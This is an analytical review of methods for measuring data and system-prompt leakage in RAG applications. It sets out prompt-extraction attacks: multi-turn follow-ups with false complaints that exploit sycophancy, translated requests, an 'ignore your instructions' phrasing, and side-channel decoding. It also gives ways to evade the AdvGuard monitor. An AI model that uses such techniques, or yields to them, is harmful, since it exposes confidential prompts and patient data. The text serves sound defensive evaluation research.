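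The share of useful content lost to redaction depends on what completeness score a useless answer would get. On plain questions, completeness falls from 0.689 for the baseline to 0.598 for extraction. That is a loss of 13% if a useless answer scores zero, 23% if it scores 0.3, and 48% if it scores 0.5. The lowest average in the paper is 0.535, for a version of SD-RAG that used only summaries, so 0.5 is possible. Scoring each question against an answer about a different article would give a direct estimate of the useless-answer score.

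As a more general remedy, Tacheny proposes fitting a curve that converts each model's cosine similarities to the scale of human ratings. This worked well on new pairs from the same benchmark but not on datasets with different rating instructions, so the Pavia team would need human ratings for some of its own facts.

The completeness score also doesn't penalise invented facts, so an answer that covers the reference facts and adds ten false ones scores the same as one that adds none. A false dose in a ward report could matter more to a nurse than a missing one. The KAIST team checked for invented facts separately and found that 3.4% of the propositions in texts rewritten by GPT-4.1 had no support in the original.

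### Do people agree on what to hide?

Any privacy score needs a list of what counts as private. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, tested how far people agree on such a list. They sorted the contents of 200 documents, from medical forms to server logs, into three classes. Mandatory items, such as passwords, are sensitive everywhere. Contextual items are sensitive only in some settings, and the rest is safe. The same words can belong to different classes. "John Hancock" is a person's name, but in "John Hancock Center" it is part of a building's name.

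They then asked 85 people to redact excerpts from a sample of the documents. The participants did not see the labels and had no written policy, only an instruction to think about what was sensitive in that type of document.

| Type of content | Share of items that participants redacted | Chance that two participants disagreed on an item |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 89.4% | 18.3% |
| Contextual | 47.7% | 32.9% |
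| Safe | 5.9% | 10.2% |

The last column shows that participants disagreed about which items to redact. The 47.7% alone doesn't show this, because everyone might have redacted the same half of the items. The chance that two participants disagreed was 32.9%, which is high given that it can't go much above 50% with two options. Some participants redacted nearly every contextual item and others hardly any, which suggests that they had different ideas of privacy and were not just careless. Participants who received an excerpt with some correct redactions already in place also tended to finish slightly closer to the labels.

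SD-RAG avoids much of this problem because an administrator writes the constraints. "Hide the names of patients" is less subjective than a general request to remove anything sensitive, but it doesn't specify whether to hide a patient's initials or the name of a doctor who is also a patient on the ward. In the test collection, Gemini's word lists determine the right answer in such cases, though the team may have corrected some of them in its manual check. The privacy score therefore partly measures whether the redacting model interprets each constraint the same way Gemini did.

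People seem to agree more often on whether a leak happened once they have a list of sensitive items. In *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in companies, annotators agreed 84% to 86% of the time on whether an agent's output had used sensitive information. Agreement on the contextual items in the redaction study was 67%. The tasks differ, so this comparison is rough.

Brynjólfsson and colleagues deal with the disagreement by making contextual items optional in their score. The score rises when a system hides mandatory items and falls when it removes safe text, but leaving a contextual item in place does not lower it. The SD-RAG collection could make a similar split by having several people read each constraint and separately scoring the words they all agree to hide.

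### The case for a word search

Despite its faults, a word search takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time and involves no second model whose mistakes could distort the comparison. *RedacBench* shows how large those distortions can be. In it, five models judged the same texts, which GPT-4.1 had masked. The security score was 36.4% with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 86.6% with GPT-5, because the stronger models were stricter about what a reader could infer. All five judges ranked the redaction methods in the same order, but the percentages are hard to interpret unless the judge is named.

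For secrets with a fixed format, a word search may miss very little. Maldonado Romero (2026), in *PrivDrift*, placed phone numbers, email addresses, US social security numbers and credit card numbers in 1,000 conversations and then tried to get three models to repeat them. A search that allowed for differences in formatting found leaks in 37.8% to 53.5% of the conversations, depending on the model. Passing the remaining answers to a model judge added at most 1.1 percentage points.

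Names and medical details vary more than card numbers. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), a study of leaks from AI agents, 100 of 200 labelled outputs disclosed sensitive content. Exact matching found 88 of the 100 and raised no false alarms. If the search in the SD-RAG experiment also missed 12% of leaks, extraction would have broken 25% of constraints under attack and the baseline 91%, so the gap would grow from 58 to 66 percentage points. But the miss rate may well be higher for redacted text, because redaction has already removed the obvious words.

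Better word lists would remove some of the remaining errors. *AgentLeak* (2026), another benchmark for agents, plants unique markers in the data and reports no false positives when it searches for them. SD-RAG's articles are synthetic, so Gemini could have given each patient a surname that occurs nowhere else, which would rule out accidental matches like Rose. Adding aliases to the lists can reduce the misses. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) compiled its list by reading 144 outputs from one model and recording every phrase that gave something away. The list was complete for those outputs, but a new model may use a phrase that isn't on it. A list with "Smith", "Dr Smith" and the doctor's initials would still miss "the only cardiologist at the Springfield Heart Institute".

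## How well do automatic leak detectors agree with people?

A word list works when the tester knows which words are secret. When a whole prompt or a long passage might leak, researchers usually use software to compare the response with the protected text. Agarwal and colleagues checked two such detectors against human labels on 200 responses. The better one, which measures text overlap, caught every leak people had found, but more than a third of the responses it flagged after the attacker's first message were false positives. Correcting for errors on that scale could lower their reported single-message leak rate from 17.7% to 11%, or even 2%.

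### Counting copied text

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, used two tests to decide whether an attack had recovered a hidden prompt. The strict test requires every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word in the attacker's guess. A changed capital letter or an extra space is enough to fail it, so they added a looser test based on ROUGE-L recall:

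$$\text{recall}(p,g)=\frac{|\text{LCS}(p,g)|}{|p|}$$

Here $|p|$ is the number of tokens in the prompt $p$, and LCS is the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both the prompt and the guess $g$, with gaps allowed. The guess counts as a leak if recall is at least 0.90.

Suppose the prompt is "Hide the names of patients in every answer", which has eight words. The guess "Always hide the names of all patients in every answer" contains all eight in order, so recall is 1. The guess "In every answer, hide the names of patients" means the same thing, but at most five of its words match the prompt in order, so recall is 0.625 and the test finds no leak.

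The choice between the two tests changes the results a lot. Across three collections of prompts, the attack on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 succeeded an average of 51.5% of the time by the strict test and 92.3% by the looser one. For GPT-4, the figures were 63.3% and 86.0%.

Neither test can detect a translated leak. Zhang and colleagues extracted the system prompt of Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, by asking for it in Japanese after the same request in English had failed. They also obtained a French version of Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt. Translated back into English, it closely matched a version Anthropic had published, apart from three missing sentences and one extra. Comparing the French text directly with the English prompt would have found almost no overlap.

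The 0.90 threshold can also misclassify answers that reveal text from retrieved documents. If a 200-token ward report contains a patient's two-word name, an answer that reveals only the name has a recall of about 0.01 and passes as safe. Conversely, if SD-RAG replaces eight restricted tokens with placeholders and an attacker prints the whole redacted text, recall against the original is $192/200=0.96$, so the answer counts as a leak even though it reveals nothing restricted.

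Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, which introduces an attack called ExtraHerO, give an example of how word overlap can mislead. The target instruction tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and write a summary of them. They scored two altered versions against it:

| Version | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
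|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same sentence, but the agent must refuse to do each step | 84.00 | 96.72 |
| The same task in different words, set out in tagged fields | 27.27 | 86.53 |

The version with the opposite meaning scores three times as high on ROUGE-L. The 84.00 is an F-score, which combines recall with the share of the guess that matches the target. The reversed sentence contains 21 of the target's 22 tokens in order, and 21 of its own 28 tokens match:

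$$F=\frac{2\times\frac{21}{22}\times\frac{21}{28}}{\frac{21}{22}+\frac{21}{28}}=0.84$$

Recall alone is 0.95, so the reversed sentence would also count as a leak under the 0.90 rule. A competitor who copied it would get an agent that refuses to do its tasks. However, if the secret was that the agent reads people's calendars, both versions reveal it. The example is also little evidence of how often such reversals happen, because there is no obvious reason why a model printing its prompt would insert "refuse to" three times.

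### Comparing meanings

Embedding similarity between the protected text and the response can catch paraphrases that word overlap misses. But like SD-RAG's completeness score, it can be high for any text on the same subject.

In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) measured the similarity score when there was nothing to leak. They removed the system prompt from Llama-3.1 8B, attacked the model and compared its responses with the removed prompt. The average similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.91 when the prompt was in place with no defence. They also tried an attack that asks only ordinary questions and uses a second model to reconstruct the prompt from the answers. With this attack, the similarity was 0.83 without the prompt and 0.91 with it.

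Refusals can also raise the similarity score. When Yang and colleagues tested their defence AREA, the average similarity was 0.41 on Llama-2-7B and 0.13 on Llama-3.1-8B, although a model judge gave both low leakage scores. They read the responses and found that Llama-2 often explained at length why it was refusing, while Llama-3.1 refused briefly. The longer explanations were closer in meaning to the system prompt but didn't reveal it.

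Sentence similarity may be a poor indicator of whether an attack succeeded. In an example from Li and colleagues, two attacks targeted the prompt of a warehouse stock bot. ExtraHerO recovered its functions, rules and output format, and scored 85.24 out of 100. The other attack scored 82.91, although it obtained only an empty stock report with a note that the bot lacked the requested information.

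Embeddings are also poor at finding small secrets in long texts, because changing one digit of a dose or one patient's name hardly affects the embedding of a whole page. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, doesn't reliably capture meaning either. In the calendar example, it also ranked the reversed instruction above the faithful one.

### Asking a language model to grade the leak

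A language model can recognise a translation, or a sentence with its meaning reversed, if it reads carefully. In LeakBench, GPT-4.1 receives the true system prompt and the response, writes a short explanation, and rates the response from 1 (least similar) to 10 (most similar). It is instructed to treat a word-for-word copy as the best case and to consider meaning if the wording differs.

A score in the middle of this scale is ambiguous, because a response might get a 5 for quoting half the prompt exactly or for loosely summarising all of it. In the automated attack on AREA, which obtained mostly paraphrases, Yang and colleagues found that the judge's scores stayed moderate while embedding similarity rose. A paraphrase may be nearly as useful to a competitor as the original, since a copied application needs the same rules but not the same wording.

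As with the privacy score, an average does not show how the leaks are distributed. An average of 5.5 could mean that half of all attacks extract the full prompt and the rest fail, or that every attack extracts a moderate amount. Reporting the share of responses above a stated score would distinguish these cases.

The judge may also underrate the leak of a short secret. If a 2,000-word prompt contains an API key and the response reveals only the key, the two texts are not very similar, so a judge that follows its instructions should give a low score, even though this may be the most damaging leak possible.

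### Testing how predictable the response was

PromptKeeper doesn't compare the two texts at all. It measures how predictable the response was to a model that had the prompt, using the mean log-likelihood:

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Pr(r_i\mid p,q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th of the response's $n$ tokens, $p$ is the system prompt and $q$ is the user's message. $M$ is about −0.1 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, and about −1.2 if it gives each a probability of 0.3. A model that is copying its prompt can usually predict the next token well, so $M$ tends to be close to zero.

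Before deployment, the operator generates many responses with the prompt and many without it, then estimates how $M$ is distributed in each group. For a new response, the software calculates the ratio

$$\Lambda=\frac{g_{\text{with}}(M)}{g_{\text{without}}(M)}$$

where each $g$ is the probability density of $M$ in that group. The software treats the response as a leak unless $\Lambda$ is below a cut-off. The operator sets the cut-off so that only a chosen share of the responses generated with the prompt, 5% by default, would pass as safe.

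This is a principled test of whether the prompt influenced the response, but influence is not the same as a harmful leak. A good answer should depend on the prompt, and in a RAG application it has to depend on the retrieved passages. A response draws on the ward report whether it names the antibiotic or the patient, and the test cannot show which of these the nurse is allowed to see.

The method also needs the probability of every token, which many commercial services don't provide. And it needs new reference distributions whenever the prompt changes, which can happen with every question in RAG. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest that a smaller model might supply approximate probabilities, but they haven't tested this.

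They also found that blocking detected leaks can itself reveal secret information. They built an email assistant with a secret limit of 100 words that returned an empty reply whenever the detector found a leak. An attacker could make the assistant repeat sentences containing different guesses at the limit. The replies were empty for guesses near 100 and normal for the others, which revealed the approximate limit. PromptKeeper avoids this by generating a new response with a harmless substitute prompt.

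### Keywords and help for a later attack

Li and colleagues propose two measures aimed at the value of a stolen prompt. For structural keyword matching, a language model reads the original prompt and lists its main components, such as the system's role, specialist terms, function names and parameters. The score is the share of these that also appear in the extracted text:

$$\text{SKM}=\frac{\text{keywords recovered}}{\text{keywords in the original prompt}}$$

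Keyword recovery separates the two attacks on the stock bot much better than sentence similarity does. ExtraHerO recovered all the keywords, and the attack that obtained the empty report recovered 43%. Even the 43% overstates the leak, because the tags in the report's template count as keywords.

Keyword matching misses the relations between the keywords. The reversed calendar instruction still mentions the calendar, the meetings and the summary, so it would probably score well. A stock bot that orders more when stock is above ten units has the same function names as one that orders more when it is below ten. The score also depends on which keywords the language model listed.

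Their other measure, adversarial utility, is the increase in the success rate of a later attack when the attacker has the extracted prompt:

$$\text{utility}=\text{ASR}_{\text{with prompt}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{without prompt}}$$

The later attack, which tried to make a chatbot print a fixed phrase, succeeded 13.33% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.67% of the time with the one from ExtraHerO.

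Some of this gain probably comes from a change in the attack's wording rather than from the leak. Without an extracted prompt, the attack told the model to ignore its instructions and print the phrase. With one, it asked for the phrase as confirmation that the model had received the text that followed, which sounds much more harmless. Another extraction method, output2prompt, recovered only 0.34% of the structural keywords on average, yet adding its text to the attack raised the success rate to 40.67%. A fairer control would keep the second wording and insert a prompt from an unrelated application.

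Adversarial utility also leaves out harm from the disclosure itself. A patient's diagnosis may be useless in a later attack on the chatbot, but the hospital still has to keep it private.

### The check against human labels

Agarwal and colleagues used ROUGE-L recall with the 0.90 threshold, applying it separately to the developer instructions and the retrieved documents. To check it, they labelled 25 responses by hand from each of their four subject areas, for both the attacker's first message and the follow-up. That made 100 responses per turn. They compared ROUGE-L and a GPT-4 judge with these labels:

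| Detector | Turn | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 1 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| ROUGE-L | 2 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 judge | 1 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 judge | 2 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.71 |

Precision is the share of responses flagged by the detector that people also labelled as leaks. In this table, recall is the share of human-labelled leaks that the detector flagged. Specificity is the share of clean responses that the detector passed, and balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity.

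The judge missed about a fifth of the leaks at turn 1 and raised more false alarms than ROUGE-L at turn 2. This result comes from one prompt and GPT-4 as of March 2024, so it is weak evidence about the GPT-4.1 judge in LeakBench or any newer model. A stronger model should make fewer reading mistakes, but it may also apply a stricter standard than people do. The five judges in *RedacBench* differed by 50 percentage points on the same texts, so they can't all have agreed closely with a human reader.

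ROUGE-L raised some false alarms even though a response has to reproduce 90% of a text to trigger one, possibly because the documents were only about 100 words long. A thorough answer to a question about such a short document might repeat most of it. The detector would flag that answer, but a human would label it "no leakage" because the team's definition of that label includes responses that simply answer the question.

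If that is the cause, the errors would mainly affect documents, because an ordinary answer doesn't need to repeat the developer instructions. They might partly explain the finding that documents leaked more often than instructions after a single message. A modest number of false alarms could produce the difference of three percentage points for the closed models, but the gap of about ten points for the open models is harder to explain this way.

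### Correcting the headline rate

Across all ten models, the detector flagged leaks in 17.7% of responses at turn 1 and 86.2% at turn 2. A simple correction for false alarms is to multiply each rate by the detector's precision. For turn 1, this gives $0.177\times0.64=0.113$, or about 11%.

Another correction starts from specificity. Because recall was 1.0 and balanced accuracy 0.92, specificity at turn 1 must have been $2\times0.92-1=0.84$. The detector therefore raised a false alarm on 16% of clean responses. If $\pi$ is the true leak rate, the reported rate $r$ should be

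$$r=\text{recall}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi=\frac{r-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{recall}-(1-\text{specificity})}=\frac{0.177-0.16}{1-0.16}\approx0.02$$

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported leak rate | 17.7% | 86.2% |
| Corrected with precision | 11.3% | 82.8% |
| Corrected with specificity | 2.0% | 81.4% |

The turn-2 rate hardly changes because most responses at that stage were real leaks, which left few clean ones to cause false alarms.

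At turn 1, the corrections disagree because they assume that different rates from the labelled sample still hold. If the detector flags 177 of 1,000 responses, the precision correction assumes that 64% of those alarms are real, as in the sample. That gives 113 leaks and 64 false alarms, so the false-alarm rate among the 887 clean responses is only 7%. The specificity correction instead keeps the sample's false-alarm rate of 16%. With 20 real leaks, the 980 clean responses produce about 157 false alarms, which gives 177 alarms in total and a precision of only 11%.

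The two could agree only if leaks were as common in the full experiment as in the sample, but they were apparently rarer. The published figures imply that about 22% of the turn-1 sample were real leaks and that the detector flagged about 35%, twice the rate it flagged in the full experiment. When leaks are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what the detector flags, so the leak rate is probably still too high after the precision correction.

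The specificity correction is also flawed because it assumes that clean responses from every model trigger false alarms equally often. Four of the ten models had reported rates below 16% at turn 1, including GPT-4 at 1.6%. That would be very unlikely if 16% of each model's clean responses set off the detector, so the false-alarm rate must vary between models, and the average depends on which models supplied the labelled responses.

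The sample is also small. The detector wrongly flagged 12 or 13 of roughly 78 clean responses in Turn 1, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 9% to 25%. At 9%, the corrected leak rate would be almost 10%. Above 17.7%, the formula gives a negative leak rate, which is impossible. The perfect recall is based on only about 22 real leaks, so the detector could normally miss one leak in ten and still have caught all of these by luck. These counts are approximate, since the figures for the GPT-4 judge don't quite fit them, perhaps because the team averaged across subject areas.

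Turn 2 had only about 15 clean responses, so the detector's specificity there is even less certain. But even with a false-alarm rate of 50%, the corrected leak rate would still be 72%. Detector error therefore doesn't change the finding that the follow-up message worked far better. Both corrections increase the difference between the turns.

The detector's low precision at turn 1 means that many of its alarms were false, which makes the reported leakage rate too high. Agarwal and colleagues instead write that, because of this lower precision, their method "likely underestimates the extent of leakage". A detector underestimates leakage when its recall is low, but theirs caught every leak in their sample.

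A larger check would take little work compared with the experiments. To measure a false-alarm rate of around 5% to within two percentage points, people would need to label about 460 clean responses. The sample should come from the same models, attacks and defences as the main test, because a defence that makes a model paraphrase may lower the detector's recall, and one that produces long refusals may raise its false-alarm rate.

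### Matching the measure to the secret

For exact secrets such as passwords, card numbers and patient record numbers, a direct search that ignores formatting is the best starting point, though the tester should decode or translate the response first. One match counts as a leak, however long the response is. ROUGE-L is more useful where the wording itself has value, as in a licensed manual, and reporting the share of the text that leaked would be better than a yes-or-no result at a threshold of 0.90.

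Detecting leaked facts from retrieved documents requires a test of meaning. *RedacBench* uses a language model to judge whether a reader could still infer each restricted or permitted fact. This approach would suit retrieved documents if people also checked a sample of the model's decisions. A single similarity score for the whole document is inadequate when only a few of its facts are restricted.

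For developer instructions, the tester can run an application on the extracted text and see whether it behaves like the original. Li and colleagues tested chatbots this way with ten general questions, and agents with web tasks. On the web tasks, copies made from most extracted prompts gave explanations similar to the original agent's, but only those from ExtraHerO reproduced a substantial share of the original's actions.

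## What changes when the attacker can try again in the same conversation?

An attacker whose first message fails can send another. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on ten models and found that the attack worked on 17.7% of first messages and 86.2% of follow-ups. GPT-4 leaked in 1.6% of its first answers and 99.9% of its second answers, so it would have looked safe in a single-turn test.

### The two-turn experiment

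Agarwal and colleagues took 200 documents from each of their four subject areas and had GPT-4 write a short question about each. They put two documents in every prompt, ran each experiment twice, and averaged the results.

In the first message, the attacker asked the question and then requested a copy of the instructions and documents, as if for record-keeping. In the second, the attacker left out the question, complained that the model had forgotten to print the material, and asked for it again. The complaint was meant to exploit sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way when a user challenges it.

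The follow-up did not always help the attacker. Gemini 1.0 Pro's leak rate on medical questions fell from 29.0% at turn 1 to 3.0% at turn 2, apparently because Google's content filter blocked many of the replies. Each rate is the share of answers that leaked at that turn, so an attacker who sends both messages succeeds at least as often as the higher rate. Detector error makes the turn-1 average unreliable but hardly affects turn 2.

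### Is it the second turn or the better message?

The follow-up differed from the first message in several ways, so the team reran the attack with parts removed, using 200 conversations per model for each version. The table gives the percentage of second answers that leaked.

| First message | Second message | All ten models | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Complaint | 21.0 | 0.5 | 55.5 |
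| Question | Complaint and request | 57.5 | 46.0 | 21.5 |
| Question and request | Request | 47.2 | 22.5 | 78.0 |
| Question and request | Complaint and request | 86.5 | 100.0 | 71.0 |

The published averages are one to four points below the plain means of the ten models' results, which is too little to change the order.

Adding the complaint to a repeated request raised the leak rate from 47.2% to 86.5%. When the first question was harmless, the complaint and request together leaked material in 57.5% of answers, even though the complaint was false because nobody had asked for the material before. The complaint alone leaked it in 21.0%. These averages hide large differences between models. Claude 2.1 leaked more often in response to a plain repeat than to the complaint and request together.

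The table lacks one useful combination, a harmless question followed by a plain request. If the two effects were additive, this combination would succeed about 18% of the time ($57.5+47.2-86.5$), almost the same rate as for a request attached to the first question. The team's test of query rewriting suggests the true figure is much higher.

### What leaked at each turn

At turn 2, most successful attacks obtained the whole prompt. These are the percentages of answers that leaked each kind of text:

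| Text leaked | Closed models, turn 1 | Closed models, turn 2 | Open models, turn 1 | Open models, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and documents | 5.3 | 67.9 | 2.6 | 63.5 |
| Documents only | 8.1 | 5.3 | 13.2 | 16.8 |
| Instructions only | 5.1 | 11.4 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Neither | 81.5 | 15.3 | 81.2 | 5.7 |

Adding the rows gives document leaks in 73.2% of the closed models' second answers and instruction leaks in 79.3%. After the first message, documents had leaked more often than instructions. On the open models, documents still leaked slightly more often in the second answer, at 80.3% compared with 77.5% for instructions. In both groups, documents leaked about five times as often after the follow-up as after the first message.

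### Defences that change places

Agarwal and colleagues tested seven defences that need no access to the model's weights. The table gives the remaining leak rates in percent, calculated from the changes they report.

| Defence | Closed, turn 1 | Closed, turn 2 | Open, turn 1 | Open, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 82.2 | 18.9 | 92.7 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 18.7 | 73.6 | 36.5 | 82.5 |
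| Defensive instruction | 11.5 | 32.0 | 18.5 | 97.3 |
| User's input in a separate turn | 11.9 | 74.7 | 14.5 | 85.3 |
| Instructions on both sides of the input | 7.6 | 76.2 | 9.8 | 95.5 |
| Tags around each part of the prompt | 22.6 | 85.6 | 21.0 | 97.5 |
| Answers in a fixed JSON format | 4.1 | 67.8 | 7.3 | 64.5 |
| Query rewriting | 0.3 | 49.8 | 1.3 | 84.8 |
| All seven | 0.0 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 59.8 |

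On closed models, query rewriting was the best single defence at turn 1, cutting the leak rate by 16.8 points. At turn 2 the defensive instruction was best, cutting the rate by 50.2 points. A developer who tested only first messages would have chosen query rewriting, and half of the conversations would then have leaked after a follow-up.

Query rewriting puts a second model, here GPT-3.5 Turbo, between the user and the application to restate each message as a short, well-formed question on the application's subject. If a nurse's message asks about antibiotics and then requests a copy of the prompt, the rewriter keeps the question about antibiotics and drops the request. But if a follow-up message contains only the request, the rewriter has nothing else to keep, so it turns the request into a polite question and passes it on.

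A rewriter that could reject messages without a question about the subject would probably do better. The attacker would have to attach a question to the attack again, and the rewriter is good at separating the two. But it would also reject some honest follow-ups, such as a nurse asking whether the model is sure.

This test also comes close to the combination missing from the earlier table. The rewriter had presumably removed the request from the first message, and in the published examples it had removed most of the complaint from the second, so the answering model saw a harmless question followed by a fairly plain request. Closed models still leaked about 50% of the time and open ones 85%, far above the 18% expected from simple addition. A request seems to work much better in a message of its own, even if the model has never refused it. In a RAG application, this makes a second turn useful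 for a reason that has little to do with pressure, because the attacker can use the first question to bring the wanted documents into the prompt and the next message to ask for them.

The average for the defensive instruction can also be misleading, because its effect varied widely between models. It cut GPT-4's turn-2 leak rate from 99.9% to 3.5%, and GPT-3.5's to almost zero, but it lowered the rates of Gemini and the two Cohere models by less than eight percentage points each. It did not help on the three open models. The worked examples increased leakage at turn 1 partly because the models leaked the examples themselves, which the team counted as a document leak.

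Even with all seven defences, the open models leaked in 59.8% of second answers, only a little less than with the JSON format alone. Model size does not explain this, since Phi-3-mini, a small open model that the team tested separately, leaked in 95.5% of second answers without defences and 0.2% with all of them. Training it on more than 1,300 examples to refuse leakage requests made no difference without the other defences.

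### Evidence from newer models

The team ran these tests in March 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. No rerun of the two-turn experiment on current models appears to have been published, so its percentages can't be assumed to apply to them. In a larger survey, Zheng and colleagues report extracting system prompts from all 41 models, using both single-turn and multi-turn methods, but they judged many of those extractions by whether repeated attempts gave consistent results.

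Newer models reliably refuse some direct requests. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, placed a secret number in the prompts of eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 160 direct attempts to obtain it failed. The team then asked the models to do ordinary, unrelated tasks and trained a small model to guess the number from the replies.

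An attacker who chose prompts based on the digits already recovered got the whole of a four-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 in 82% of cases, compared with 44% using fixed prompts. Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to suppression, in which a model told to protect a value leaves a pattern by avoiding that value elsewhere. For example, a model guarding a number that contains a 7 might write fewer 7s in other numbers. The guesses for each digit of Claude Opus 4.6's secret were no better than chance when the model had a one-line confidentiality instruction, but 64% were right when it had a long and detailed policy.

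For this attack to work, the attacker has to know the length of the secret and train a decoder on the same model, and the application has to name the value it is protecting. Two of the eight models never leaked above chance for secrets of four digits or more. A patient's name in a ward report is also a different target from a random number, though the team inferred facts such as health conditions from routine replies, less accurately. The result still weakens the case for defences that leave restricted text in the prompt and rely on the model not to disclose it, because a refusal doesn't prove that the conversation revealed nothing.

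### Watching the conversation for an attack

A developer can also monitor what the user writes for attacks spread over many messages. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes AdvGuard, which does this without needing access to the prompt, the replies or the model's internals. It is designed to protect developer instructions, not retrieved documents.

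A classifier first gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks the message if the score is above 0.8. The software then compares the embedding of each message that passes with those of earlier messages in the session. It links the message to its closest match if their similarity exceeds a threshold, which the team set using 10,000 harmless queries. Linked messages form a cluster $C$, with the score

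$$s_C=\sum_{(i,j)\in C}w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the similarity of two linked messages. Thirty rewordings of one request, each with a similarity of 0.8 to an earlier one, would have 29 links and a score of 23.2. Two related questions from a nurse might score 0.8.

A statistical outlier test flags clusters with unusually high scores. Some of these will be harmless, since a user who revises one letter thirty times also sends many similar messages. A small neural network therefore checks how the links are arranged, for example whether many messages branch off a single one or each follows from the last. If it classifies the cluster as an attack, the software blocks the rest of the session.

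Nayan and colleagues mixed messages from four published attacks into three collections of ordinary conversations. AdvGuard caught every attack message and wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of the harmless ones. The researchers also placed AdvGuard in front of four open models and tested it against two automated attacks that could revise their messages after each reply. These attacks recovered the exact prompt 73% to 95% of the time without a defence and at most 1% of the time with AdvGuard. All four models were small, and one was GPT-2, from 2019.

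Most of this design is not used against a two-turn attack. The software analyses a cluster only once it contains 30 messages, because shorter histories gave unstable results. Until then, detection depends entirely on the classifier that reads each message alone. The classifier caught 96.4% of the messages in the attack set from Agarwal and colleagues and flagged 0.09% of harmless ones. In a separate test on the ordinary conversations, it caught only 69% of attack messages, so its performance varies a lot with the kind of attack.

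An attacker can also reword a blocked message. If each new wording had a 3.6% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 would pass is

$$1-0.964^{20}\approx0.52$$

Real attempts would not be independent, since a classifier that catches one wording will often catch similar ones. But the attacker learns from each blocked attempt which wordings to abandon. According to the paper, only messages that pass the classifier enter the graph, so blocked attempts might never count as evidence against the session.

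AdvGuard's memory covers one session. It assumes that all of a user's related messages arrive under the same session identifier and that attackers don't work together across accounts. It also resets its graph periodically, for example every 24 hours. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread messages over several identities, but argue that this would require more queries. The increase is small for an attack that needs two messages.

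Monitoring is also harder for retrieved documents, because a nurse who asks thirty questions about one patient and an attacker who does the same would produce similar clusters. The monitor might distinguish requests for the prompt from medical questions, but it cannot determine which medical answers the user is allowed to have.

### Pressure on a model that lacks the text

Pre-redaction should also limit multi-turn attacks, because the answering model still receives only the redacted text. This is inferred from the design; *SD-RAG* did not test it and lists malicious multi-turn questioning among the things it left out.

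The argument can be made more precise. Let $C$ be the original retrieved context, $C_r$ the redacted version and $A_1,\dots,A_n$ the answers in a conversation. If the answering model and the attacker have no other source of information about $C$, and $C_r$ stays the same throughout, then

$$I(C;A_1,\dots,A_n)\le I(C;C_r)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. However many messages the attacker sends, the answers cannot reveal more about the original passages than the redacted text does. This also covers the indirect leaks that Fairoze and colleagues found, since a model does not suppress a number it has never seen.

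This limit depends on how well the context is redacted. If a follow-up made the model print all of its redacted context, extraction's privacy score would fall to about 0.72, based on the higher estimate of what the redacting model missed in the single-turn test. The single-prompt baseline has no such lower bound on its score.

Pre-redaction might therefore regain, over several turns, the advantage it seems to lose on better models. A large model could follow the baseline's rules against a single crude message and still leak information in response to the next, as GPT-4 did when it had no defensive instruction. But GPT-4 resisted the follow-up quite well when it had such an instruction, so a fair comparison would have to include one in the baseline.

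### What the history may contain

The inequality assumes a fixed redacted context, but a real conversation has a history, and the system usually retrieves new passages for each question. SD-RAG's published design covers one question, so a developer would have to decide how to extend it to multiple turns.

The history that reaches the answering model may include the user's messages, earlier answers and redacted passages, but never the original passages. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the follow-up succeeded because the documents from turn 1 were still in the conversation. If an application redacted passages for its current prompt but saved the raw ones in its log and loaded that log at the next turn, the attacker could ask for the earlier material. If the answering model can run its own searches, the results must also pass through the redacting model first.

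The redacting model should not see the conversation. Earlier messages could help it work out who "she" refers to, but they could also contain instructions to leave names in.

There is more reason to use the conversation history for retrieval. If a nurse asks about a patient's antibiotic and then writes "and the dose?", the second message alone is useless as a search query. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested retrieval systems on questions revealed over several turns and found that earlier turns generally provide useful context for the search. One safe arrangement would be to have a rewriter read the conversation and produce a complete question, provided that it never sees raw passages. The attacker could then influence what the software fetches, as in the single-turn case, but could not give instructions to the redacting model.

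### Redacting the same passage twice

A single-turn test cannot detect redaction errors that appear only when a passage is retrieved again. SD-RAG redacts a fresh copy of the passages for every question. If the same ward report is retrieved again at turn 2, the redacting model may miss a name that it caught at turn 1, either because its output varies or because the passage now sits beside different text.

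Suppose it misses a given item 22% of the time, independently on each occasion. After five redactions, the chance that the item has appeared at least once is

$$1-0.78^5\approx0.71$$

If the redactor always makes the same mistakes, the figure stays at 22%. The true figure is presumably somewhere between the two, and evaluators could measure it by redacting each article several times and comparing the results. An attacker wouldn't need clever wording to exploit this, only a reason to ask about the same report again.

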